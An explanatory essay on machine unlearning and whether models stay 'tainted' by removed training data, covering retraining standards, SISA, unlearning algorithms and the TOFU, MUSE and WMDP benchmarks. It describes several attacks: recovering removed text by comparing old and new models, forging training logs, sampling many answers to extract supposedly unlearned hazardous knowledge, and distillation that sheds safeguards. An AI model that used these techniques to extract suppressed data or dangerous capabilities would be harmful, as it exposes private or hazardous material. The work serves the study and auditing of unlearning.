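# Does a model stay tainted by its training after the learned content is removed?

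## What it means for a model to be derived from problematic training

Some of the data used to train an AI model can later turn out to be a problem. *AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) lists private information, copyrighted material, toxic text, and data so poor that it damages the model. A developer may also discover that training taught the model something dangerous or gave it a bad disposition. Training a replacement from scratch on cleaner data can cost too much, so developers look for ways to remove the unwanted part from the existing model or to make a new model from it. Provenance taint is the claim that the result remains objectionable because of what went into its training or into the training of a model it came from. This claim can mean quite different things, and evidence that settles one version often has no bearing on another.

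### Weights and training

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected computing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, or parameter, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) describe how a language model uses its weights in *The Files are in the Computer*. A program splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words), feeds them into the first layer, and uses the weights to compute each layer from the one before. The last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the prompt, and repeats the process.

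Training sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. For each piece of text, the training program compares the network's predictions with the token that actually follows, works out which direction of change in each weight would make that token more likely, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. After training on enough fairy tales, the network gives "time" a high probability after "once upon a", though no single weight holds the phrase. The effect of any one document ends up spread across the network and mixed with the effects of all the others, so nobody can find a document in the weights and delete it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an administrator can find and delete a record.

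Much of what a model learns in training is general, such as grammar, common facts, and skills that many documents support, but some of it is specific to particular texts. Cooper and Grimmelmann call a text memorised when someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model.

### Making one model from another

Fine-tuning continues training from the finished weights on a smaller, more specialised set of data. Unlearning also starts from the finished weights, but its aim is to remove a piece of knowledge, a capability or a behaviour. The developer picks a forget set (the examples whose effect should go) and a retain set (the examples whose effect should stay), and an algorithm adjusts the weights accordingly. Achille and colleagues explain that some algorithms estimate how much the forget set changed the weights during training, reverse that change, and then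 add a little random noise to cover errors in the estimate. According to Bogen and colleagues, most methods for generative models only make unwanted output less likely. This is suppression, which stops the model from showing what it learned, whereas erasure would leave nothing to recover.

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) define untraining as removing only the influence of the particular examples in the forget set. They use "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that those examples illustrate. The standard for both is a reference model retrained from scratch without the data in question.

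Developers use pruning and quantisation to make a model smaller and save memory and computing time, hoping to keep its behaviour the same. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) defines pruning as removing weights or whole channels that contribute little to the output, and quantisation as lowering the precision of the numbers. For example, a weight of 0.4137 might become 0.41.

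In distillation, a developer trains a second network, the student, to imitate the outputs of the first, the teacher. If the developer has full access to the teacher, the student can learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, usually after flattening them so that the less likely tokens count for more. With less access, the developer trains the student on text that the teacher has generated.

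| Operation | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Copied, then changed | Not needed |
| Unlearning | Copied, then changed | Not needed |
| Pruning | Copied, minus the deleted ones | Not needed |
| Quantisation | Copied, in rounded form | Not needed |
| Distillation into a new network | Not copied | Passed from teacher to student |

Models often combine these routes. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Meta made its Llama-3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters by pruning Llama-3.1 and then distilling. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and then trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), a study of the signals that lineage (the chain of models and datasets from which a model came) leaves in weights, still found an almost perfect match between that model and its Qwen base (0.999 or higher on a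 scale that ends at 1).

Sources disagree about whether a model trained on another model's outputs is derived from it. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, annotators marked a model as derived only if it reused another model's weights, not just its architecture or code. Thakur and Khoury (2026) use the same criterion in *Training Leaves Traces*, so they count a student with fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher even if it mimics the teacher perfectly. The licence of the image generator Stable Diffusion, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), uses a broader definition that covers any model created by "transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters, activations or output" to get similar performance, explicitly including distillation. The broader definition is more useful for questions about taint because it leaves open whether outputs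 can carry a problem from one model to another. A derived model is therefore one made by changing another model's weights or by training on another model's outputs.

### Four senses of taint

A person who calls a derived model tainted may have any of these in mind:

- History. The model would not exist, at least in its present form, without the problematic training.
- Content. Someone can still get the problematic material out of the model.
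- Latent capability or trait. The model still has what the training taught, or regains it with little effort.
- Detectable ancestry. The model has a measurable property, a fingerprint, that indicates which model it came from.

Each can hold without the others. Take a document that was in the training data but that the model never memorised. Triantafillou and colleagues make this precise with a score from earlier work by Feldman. For a training example *x*,

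memorisation(*x*) = P(correct on *x*, with *x* in the training data) − P(correct on *x*, with *x* left out),

where the probabilities run over repeated training runs with different random choices. A photograph of a cat that somebody has mislabelled "chair" gets a high score, because only a model that trained on that very photograph would label it a chair. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores near zero. It belongs to the model's history all the same, but taking its influence out would leave the model practically as it was.

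Clear cases of a model reproducing text it never trained on are harder to find. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, prompted them with the first 25 tokens of training documents, and collected the cases where a model produced the next 25 exactly. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 per cent of the passages. With a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 per cent. Near-duplicates and fragments therefore explain most of the 40 per cent, and some of the other passages were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. Verbatim completions of long passages with no source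 at all in the training data seem to be rare. But the difference between the two figures also shows that whether a model "never trained on this text" can depend on what counts as the same text.

Facts removed from training data are easier to reconstruct than exact wording. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's records. The model has still trained on the records of similar people, so a user who types in that person's address and a few other details may get an accurate answer about that person's health.

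A model can keep a capability after every trace of the texts it learned it from is gone. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that if the forget set contains only unmemorised examples of a behaviour, perfect untraining would leave the model unchanged, so it would still show the behaviour. A model can also learn a dangerous skill from lawful documents alone, without any problematic training. Conversely, a model might recite a protocol word for word and still be unable to help someone adapt it.

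A model can also be derived from a problematic teacher without acquiring the teacher's problematic trait. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) studied DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that scored 45 points higher for censorship on China-sensitive questions than on matched control questions. Student models trained on its outputs improved at financial reasoning, but their censorship stayed at the level of the American base model. The study covers one trait of one teacher and comes from CTGT, a vendor with an interest in the result.

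A model can have detectable ancestry without being derived from problematic training in the other senses, and can be derived from it in those senses without having detectable ancestry. Thakur and Khoury compute a score from weights alone that is near 1 for a model and its fine-tuned, pruned or quantised descendants, and near 0 for independent models and distilled students. The calculation does not depend on what the model can do, so a harmless descendant matches as well as a harmful one. The score is also symmetric. If a developer fine-tunes a clean model on stolen documents, the clean parent matches its child even though the parent never trained on those documents, and the match alone is not enough to determine which came first.

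Conversely, a student can learn a great deal from its teacher and still score near 0. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* compared the distilled Llama-3.2-1B with TinyLlama-1.1B, which has the same architecture, a similar size and no teacher. Both scored 0.831 on the study's measure of how models represent truth internally. Other tests do detect a teacher's influence, so a claim that ancestry is undetectable is only as good as the tests behind it. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compared models' responses rather than their weights. It tested two students of DeepSeek-R1 and twelve models that developers had built on those students, and found that all of them gave answers closer to R1's than their original base models did.

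### Models A, B, C and D

A hypothetical example helps separate these questions. A developer trains model A on a million documents. It obtained a thousand of them unlawfully, and training on those thousand also gives A a dangerous skill. After a complaint, the developer runs an unlearning algorithm on A, with the thousand documents as the forget set, to get model B. It then prunes B to get C, which is small enough to run on cheaper hardware. Finally, it trains a new, randomly initialized network on B's outputs to get D.

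B's weights are A's weights with adjustments. Does that make B a product of the unlawful documents, even though they were only 0.1 per cent of the data and the developer could have built a very similar model without them? Can anyone still extract their text from B, either with an unusual prompt or by working on the weights directly? A relearning test trains a model briefly to see how fast a removed capability returns. Would B regain the skill faster than a model that never had it would learn it? Could an outsider tell that B came from A, or that somebody had removed something?

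C's history has one more step, pruning, which complicates the other questions. Pruning might delete whatever remnants of the text and the skill were left after unlearning, or it might equally delete the adjustments that were suppressing them. Whether an outsider could still connect C with A depends on how much of the fingerprint is in the remaining weights.

D contains none of A's weights. Everything it has from A reached it through B's outputs, so the question about history is whether one model can descend from another through text alone. If B never outputs the unlawful passages or uses the skill, could D still pick up either from B's outputs? Could D acquire something that no reader of those outputs would notice? And does D resemble B closely enough for a test to identify B as its teacher?

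### Who asks

A safety team wants to know what a malicious user could do with B, C or D. It could accept a descendant of A that has permanently lost the skill, but it would have to worry about a model with an unproblematic history that learned the same skill from library books.

Rights holders tend to ask whether a model contains their work. The *New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI's models had memorised large quantities of its articles. Its examples showed a model continuing articles for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. OpenAI called this kind of prompting misuse. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that memorisation happens during training, so the text is in the model whether or not a user draws it out. On their account, a filter that blocks B's output would not remove a copy inside B. A person who demands erasure under the EU's data protection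 law may want something different. Bogen and colleagues observe that such a request might have nothing to do with suppressing outputs, and that suppression would probably not satisfy a law that calls for removing training data.

Regulators sometimes look at the size of the change. Under the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Pruning B would normally use far less than that. Other authorities have acted on a model's history by issuing model deletion orders, which require a company to destroy a model because of how the company made or used it.

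Model owners care about ancestry because they want to control copies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude for distillation. Anthropic also objects that it expects models built this way to gain Claude's capabilities but lose its safeguards. This is a prediction from an interested party, but distillation can fail to pass on things people wanted to keep.

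Customers have their own reasons to ask which model theirs was derived from. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a company that pays a vendor to fine-tune a particular base model and needs to check that the vendor did so. It also cites evidence that adversarial prompts, which attackers design to make a model misbehave, work better on a fine-tuned model if the attacker developed them on its parent rather than on an unrelated model. For that reason alone, a customer running C would have reason to ask about A, even with no interest in the thousand documents.

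## Retraining without the data as the standard for removal

The simplest answer to the complaint about model A would be to delete A and train a new model on the other 999,000 documents. The thousand unlawful documents would have no direct part in the new model's training. The retrained model is also the standard for judging methods that need less computation. If nobody can distinguish B from a model that never trained on the documents, then by this standard the unlearning algorithm has removed their influence.

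### Comparing distributions of models

Comparing B with a single retrained model would not be enough, because training involves chance. The initial weights are random. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that the order of the examples is usually random too, and that parallel computations can finish in an unpredictable order. A developer who trains twice on the same data therefore gets two different sets of weights. Their definition instead requires that training with the data and then unlearning them produce each possible model with exactly the same probability as training without them.

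Few methods other than some form of retraining can meet that definition, so researchers often use a looser one. It borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Triantafillou and colleagues give a version by Neel and co-authors from 2021. In slightly simplified notation, it requires both of these inequalities to hold for every set *R* of possible models:

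P[Unlearn(Train(*D*), *S*, *D*) ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε · P[Train(*D* ∖ *S*) ∈ *R*] + δ

P[Train(*D* ∖ *S*) ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε · P[Unlearn(Train(*D*), *S*, *D*) ∈ *R*] + δ

Here *D* is the full training data, *S* is the forget set, and *D* ∖ *S* is everything in *D* except *S*. Train is the randomized training algorithm, and Unlearn is the algorithm that tries to remove *S* from the trained model. The symbol ∈ means "belongs to", so each P is the probability that a procedure produces a model in *R*. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance.

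For example, let *R* be all the models that complete a certain sentence from the forget set, and suppose that retraining produces such a model with probability 0.20. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so unlearning may produce such a model with probability at most 0.20 × 1.105 + δ, or about 0.221 + δ. The other inequality sets a minimum of (0.20 − δ)/1.105, which is about 0.181 if δ is negligible. Even if retraining could never produce a model in *R*, unlearning could do so with probability up to δ, which is why δ should be tiny. Setting ε and δ to zero gives the exact definition of Bourtoule and colleagues.

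The standard sets a minimum for performance on the forget set because a model that does much worse there than a retrained model would is also showing the effect of that data. The minimum applies even though a developer who wants to remove a sentence would presumably be happy if the model never completed it. Achille and colleagues give the example of a model that tells cats from dogs. After it forgets a photograph of a dog, it should give the label it would have given without ever training on the photograph, rather than start calling the dog a cat. They warn that forcing a model to do badly on particular examples can make those examples more visible and expose them to attack.

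The same inequalities can apply to a model's outputs instead of its weights. This requirement is weaker because two models can give the same answers and still differ internally in ways that a relearning test might reveal.

A developer can also prepare for deletion by using differential privacy during the original training. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, the resulting model already meets the requirement for any single record without further changes. For *k* records, however, the standard guarantee weakens from ε to *k*ε. With ε at 0.1 and a thousand documents, *k*ε is 100, and the resulting limit of e^100, a number with 44 digits, is too high to rule anything out.

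### Removing examples and removing what they teach

The developer's choice of forget set determines what the retrained model lacks. The memorisation score shows this for a single example. Suppose a model completes a unique phrase with probability 0.95 if the document containing it was in the training data, and 0.10 if it was not. The score is the difference, 0.85. For a fact that many other documents state, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.94, which gives a score of 0.01. Perfect untraining brings the model to the second probability in each case, so it removes the phrase, apart from what the model could have guessed anyway, and barely affects the model's recall of the fact.

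Information can get a low score even when it is harmful and not widely known. If two documents contain the same private phrase, leaving out either one makes little difference because the other is still there, so each scores close to zero. Leaving out both would remove the phrase.

Training on one example also affects how a model handles others, which Triantafillou and colleagues call cross-influence. If an example has a high memorisation score but little cross-influence, untraining it makes the model fail on that example without affecting its performance on others. If both are high, untraining it also damages the model's performance on other examples.

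Their definition of unlearning uses a different reference model. They write *S*^full for all the training examples that show a behaviour, and the forget set *S* may be only a sample of these. Untraining aims for a model trained on everything except *S*, while unlearning aims for one trained on everything except *S*^full. The two goals coincide only if the developer has found every relevant example. Suppose A trained on the thousand unlawful documents and also on three thousand lawful ones that teach parts of the same dangerous skill. Untraining the thousand would leave whatever the three thousand taught. Unlearning the skill would have to remove that too, even though the algorithm might never be given the lawful documents.

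Algorithms for one goal can do badly at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Goel and co-authors in which untraining algorithms failed catastrophically when the forget set contained only part of the corrupted training data. They also concede that some capabilities have no sensible *S*^full. For example, an image model's ability to detect edges might come from almost any of its training images, so excluding all the relevant examples would leave almost nothing to train on.

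Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, agree that researchers use "machine unlearning" for several goals, but they would reserve the term for the one that Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. They focus on what they call derived capabilities, which come from the forget set but extend well beyond it. In their example, a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission, and the model becomes better at mathematics in general. If a model retrained without that data would lack this improvement, an unlearned model must lose it too, even if the developer wants to keep it. An algorithm that blocks the original solutions but preserves the improvement may be useful, but on their account it has not removed the data's influence.

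Yoon and colleagues also answer the objection that a retrained model is the wrong reference. Such a model may still answer questions about the forget set because other documents contain the same information, or it may invent answers because it lacks evidence. They accept both points but reply that removing the influence of some data and controlling what a model says are separate goals, and that the second needs its own name and tests. This seems right, but it means perfect untraining may do little for a person who wants a fact to disappear.

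How much remains also depends on what counts as a copy, as the retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues showed. They then deliberately exploited this by fine-tuning models on short fragments and other disguised versions of a text. The models reproduced the text, even though the training set did not contain it under the usual tests for overlap. Ordinary data can have a similar effect by accident. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the retraining experiment with OLMo-2-1B and found that many of the passages the model had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate, which tend to exist in many slightly different versions. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites evidence that deliberately planting near-copies can preserve a model's behaviour even through exact retraining.

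### What exact removal costs

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for the models it released. That was only about a tenth of its spending on computing for research and development, and a developer who retrains would not have to repeat most of the rest. Retraining is still far too expensive to do every time somebody asks for a deletion. Achille and colleagues add that a retrained model can behave differently enough from the old one to break software that depends on it. This can happen even when the model is retrained on the same data.

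Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to redo only part of the training, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The developer splits the data into shards and trains one model on each, without sharing information between them. The system answers a question by taking a majority vote of the models' outputs. When someone asks to have a document removed, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer can save more time by feeding each shard to its model in slices and storing the weights before each new slice. Retraining can then start from the last stored version that predates the document.

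With *N* shards of *M* slices each, removing one document is at most *N*(*M* + 1)/2 times faster than retraining everything, or 510 times faster for 20 shards and 50 slices. The advantage shrinks quickly with more requests because they fall in different shards. Eight random requests would affect six or seven of the 20 shards on average. In the experiments, the speed-up was 4.63 times for eight requests on shopping records and 2.45 times for 18 requests on images of house numbers, with accuracy falling by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in a thousand categories, the speed-up was only 1.36 times for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced this loss to about two points, but any problem in the other data would remain.

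Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Achille and colleagues note that every question also has to go through every model, which takes more time and storage. Smaller shards reduce the computation needed for each deletion, but *SoK* (2026), a survey, concludes that later refinements have not removed the trade-off. The developer also has to plan for deletion before training starts. A is a single network trained on all the data at once, so sharding cannot help with the complaint about it.

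Another approach keeps a single model and records its training in detail. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates during a period of further training, and saved intermediate versions of the model. To delete some examples, the program returns to the last version saved before any of them was used and repeats the training from there, with blank placeholders in their place. In a test on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with a random 5 per cent of the examples deleted, the result was bit-for-bit identical to that of a separate run without those examples.

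This is exact, but it takes little computation only if the deleted examples all came late in training. If A saw each of its documents once in random order, the first of the thousand unlawful ones would appear, on average, about a thousandth of the way through, so the developer would have to repeat about 99.9 per cent of the training.

X also shows that "the model trained without the data" can mean more than one thing. A developer could leave blanks where the removed examples were, or close the gaps so that later examples move up into earlier batches. Both procedures leave out the same data, but on a smaller model they produced different weights in all four deletion tests. A developer who claims to have matched retraining therefore has to specify which procedure they mean.

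The order of training causes a deeper problem for methods that avoid full retraining. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets, one of which taught them to refuse unsafe requests. They put this safety data first, second, third or last and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Then they tried to remove its effect with algorithms that use only the forget set. Without the safety data, all four training histories are identical, so the four models should have ended up alike, but they did not. In one test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 if the safety data had come first and by only 2.9 if it had come last. The order also changed the loss of accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by more than 20 percentage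 points.

A proof for a simple linear model shows that the difference between two models with different training histories can grow exponentially during unlearning, so at most one of them can stay close to the retrained reference. The proof does not cover large neural networks or methods that also use the retain set or prepare for deletion during training. But for methods that use only the forget set, developers have good reason not to assume that an algorithm that worked on one model will bring another close to retraining.

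### Why the weights cannot prove removal

Suppose the developer of A claims to have retrained it without the unlawful data and hands over the new weights. An inspector who finds a long unlawful passage in the model has good evidence that the passage was in the training data. Finding no such passage is much weaker evidence that the data was left out, since most documents leave no recognisable trace.

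Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that inspecting a model's weights cannot show whether it was trained on a given document, because a developer can reach the same weights with or without it. Each training step changes the weights according to the average effect of a small batch of examples, and a different batch can have almost exactly the same average effect. They compare a model to a castle built from Lego bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend wants a brick back, the builder can return an identical unused brick lent by another friend and leave the castle as it is.

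A training log does not fully solve the problem. An inspector could ask for the intermediate weights and the batches, repeat each step, and check that the results agree up to small rounding errors. But a dishonest developer who has the real log can search for substitute batches that leave out the unlawful documents and produce nearly the same steps. The forged log would describe a training run without those documents, even though the developer had never changed the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that they ran a particular algorithm in a way outsiders could check.

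Later work suggests that logs are harder to forge than this implies. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the errors that occur naturally when someone repeats a training step on different hardware. Existing forgeries often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger, so an inspector who knew the normal size of these errors would notice the forgery. They conjecture that finding a perfect substitute for the original data may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, a randomly chosen example has a vanishingly small chance of working as a substitute.

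These results make a detailed log much better evidence than Thudi and colleagues feared, at least against known attacks. They do not help an inspector who has only the final weights. That inspector would have to rule out every possible training run that used the documents, and nobody knows how to do that.

### Recovering removed data by comparing two models

Even exact retraining, honestly carried out, can leave the removed data exposed if somebody has kept the old model. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models on several text collections, then repeated the fine-tuning from the original models without a tenth of the text. Their attacker knows part of each removed passage, such as its first half, and has access to the models from before and after the removal. The table shows how often the attacker recovered the rest of the passage exactly.

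| Removed text | Language model | New model only | Old model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Fictional authors' biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Fictional authors' biographies | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

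In a further test on synthetic medical records, the attacker recovered none of them exactly from the new model, 14 per cent from the old one, and 21 per cent using both together. The difference between the two models points to what the developer removed. Adding unrelated text to the new training data reduced the success rate only slightly. Adding enough random noise during training lowered it to about the rate for the old model alone, but made the new model much less useful.

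The new model alone revealed almost nothing about the removed data, so the removal met the definition, which covers only the new model. A developer who never let outsiders use the old model, A, would face little risk from this attack. But a developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded, and publishing a corrected version lets anyone with the old one compare the two.

### A model that could have arisen without the data

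Bourtoule and colleagues require the developer to produce a model that "could plausibly have been trained" without the data, a standard they compare to plausible deniability. Retraining from scratch is one way to do this, but they do not insist on it. If an algorithm turned A into B so well that B met the exact definition, B would count as clean even though it would not exist if the developer had never used the unlawful documents. This is because a training run without the documents could have produced the same model with the same probability.

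The standard therefore does not address objections to B's history itself, for instance that the developer should not benefit from a model built with unlawful material. Models with a more direct connection to that material can also meet the standard. The definition holds the training algorithm fixed, so if the developer chose the algorithm's settings by testing them on all million documents, the retrained model still benefits from those tests. And if an earlier model trained on the unlawful thousand wrote some of the other 999,000 documents, retraining uses that text again. Triantafillou and colleagues recall that Cao and Yang, who introduced the term "unlearning" in 2015, wanted systems that could forget data "and their lineages". The inequalities cover such derived text only if someone includes it in the forget set.

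## Testing whether an unlearned language model still holds the knowledge

The developer of A is unlikely to retrain it to remove a thousand documents when an unlearning algorithm costs much less. The resulting model, B, may fail every question about those documents, either because it has lost the knowledge or because it still holds the knowledge but no longer expresses it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the main families of gradient-based algorithms and found none that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. How far a method seems to fall short of that standard depends heavily on the test used.

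### Three ways to make a model forget

A model's loss on a text is the average of −log *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Ordinary training lowers the loss. Gradient difference lowers it on the retain set but raises it on the forget set, by minimising

−Loss(forget set) + λ · Loss(retain set),

where λ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term the method is called gradient ascent.

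The loss on the forget set has no upper limit. It is about 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9, 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, and 23 for one in ten billion, so an algorithm that maximizes it can always gain by making the text less likely. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that a retrained Llama2-7B gave a wide range of probabilities to the correct answers in a forget set, so pushing them all as low as possible makes many of them lower than retraining would. Asked about a book by an invented author, the retrained model made up a plausible title. A collapsed model just repeated the word "keen", but an objective that rewards only low likelihood scores it higher than the retrained model.

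Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a popular refinement. It replaces the forget-set term with

(2/β) · log(1 + *r*^β),

where *r* is the text's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original one, and β is a setting. Once *r* is close to zero the whole expression is too, so the algorithm gains little by going further.

Entropy maximisation pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards a uniform distribution, while training normally on the retain set. The entropy of a prediction is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, summed over every token *i* that could come next, and it is highest when all tokens are equally likely. This at least gives the method a natural stopping point, though a retrained model's predictions would not be uniform, since it would still follow grammar and make reasonable guesses. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* tested this method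 on questions about hazardous knowledge.

In that 2026 study, accuracy fell nearly to chance, but the model also did substantially worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

Representation misdirection (RMU) acts inside the network. Each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. RMU, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, minimises

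Σ ‖*h*(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖² over forget-set tokens + λ · Σ ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² over retain-set tokens.

Here *h*(*t*) is the hidden state of token *t* at a chosen layer, *h*₀(*t*) is its value in the original model, *u* is a fixed random direction and *c* is a number that sets how far to push. The later layers therefore receive something close to noise on forget-set text, but should receive the same hidden states as in the original model on other text.

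### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP count as forgetting

Most studies test these methods on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Material to remove | What counts as forgetting | Retrained model available |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Answers statistically similar to a retrained model's | Yes |
| MUSE | News articles or books | No copying, no correct answers, no sign that the text was in the training data | Yes |
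| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Multiple-choice accuracy near chance | No |

For TOFU, researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about fictitious authors and then try to remove some of them. One common version removes 400 questions about 20 authors. For each question, they compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct answer, adjusted for length. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of a model retrained without those questions. A *p*-value near 1 means that the test detects no difference between them. *TOFU* (2024) reports values from 0.77 to 0.99 for pairs of models that had never trained on the questions, which is a rough benchmark for successful unlearning. However, *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that the result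 depends heavily on whether the correct answer appears in its original or reworded form.

*MUSE* (2024) requires that the model not continue passages word for word, not answer questions about them, and not show detectable signs of having trained on them. An algorithm can fail the last requirement by raising the loss too little or too much. The privacy score is 0 for a model retrained without the passages, but *GROM* (2026) reports scores above 100 for NPO and gradient difference on the news articles. MUSE's criteria also combine different goals, since a retrained model might still answer some of the questions.

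WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that serve as a proxy for dangerous capabilities. The biology part has 1,273 questions, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), and guessing gives a score of about 25 per cent. The aim of unlearning is to bring the model's score close to that level without lowering its score on MMLU.

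In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026), Ataee and Triantafillou asked whether these benchmarks measure the removal of a concept or only the removal of particular examples (untraining). They applied 12 unlearning methods to models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how sensitive the loss was to small changes in each weight, and how much that sensitivity shifted during unlearning. They did this for the forget set, for harmless text on neighbouring subjects, and for general text.

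On TOFU and MUSE's news articles, most runs left the sensitivities almost unchanged. Ataee and Triantafillou consider this consistent with untraining, because removing a few facts added by fine-tuning may need only a tiny adjustment. On WMDP, which targets a whole field of knowledge, many methods caused much larger shifts, often in subjects they were not meant to change. Direct preference optimisation, for example, shifted the sensitivities for neighbouring subjects by 17.8 per cent and those for the forget set by only 7.6 per cent. RMU was the only method on Llama-3.1-8B that shifted the forget set more than the neighbouring subjects, by 7.1 per cent compared with 6.0 per cent. Results for MUSE's books, which are specific texts but also describe a single fictional world, fell in between.

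The evidence for TOFU and the news articles is ambiguous, as Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge, because a method that fails to remove anything also leaves the weights almost unchanged. Benchmarks that add knowledge by fine-tuning also call for caution because a developer could remove all of that knowledge, without losing any other, by going back to the model from before fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) makes this point for models that handle both images and text, and found that they forgot knowledge from their original training more slowly than knowledge added by fine-tuning. Model A learned from its thousand documents during its main training, so a good result on TOFU is limited evidence that the same algorithm would work on A.

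### Asking for the most likely answer

The usual test takes the model's most probable token at every step, so each question has one answer. On MUSE's news articles, a Llama2-7B model scored 56.3 out of 100 for overlap with the true continuation of a passage and 63.7 for including the right keywords in its answers to questions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that unlearning with NPO reduced these scores to 0.3 and 41.3. The model had almost stopped copying the articles, but it still gave many of the facts.

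A low multiple-choice score can also mislead, because the score alone may not distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has stopped working on the subject. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) examined a Zephyr-7B model that scored 26 per cent on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning with NPO, almost exactly chance. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90 per cent of the time. When they removed the options and asked for a written answer, it produced gibberish.

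The language of the test also matters, because a model that passes in English might still answer in another language. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* extended TOFU to five languages and found that forgetting in one language carries over unevenly to others, most strongly to those with a related origin and script.

### Sampling many answers

Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a user who asks again can get a different answer. If an answer has a 2 per cent chance of revealing a fact, the chance that at least one of 128 answers does so is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92 per cent. Reisizadeh and colleagues built their 2025 measure on this idea. If *S*₁ to *S*ₖ are the scores of *k* independent answers to a question, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete one, then

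leak@*k* = E[max(*S*₁, …, *S*ₖ)],

the expected score of the most revealing answer. They sampled 200 answers per question to estimate it. The table shows results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on TOFU, where a separate language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

| Model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 16 | *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
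| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
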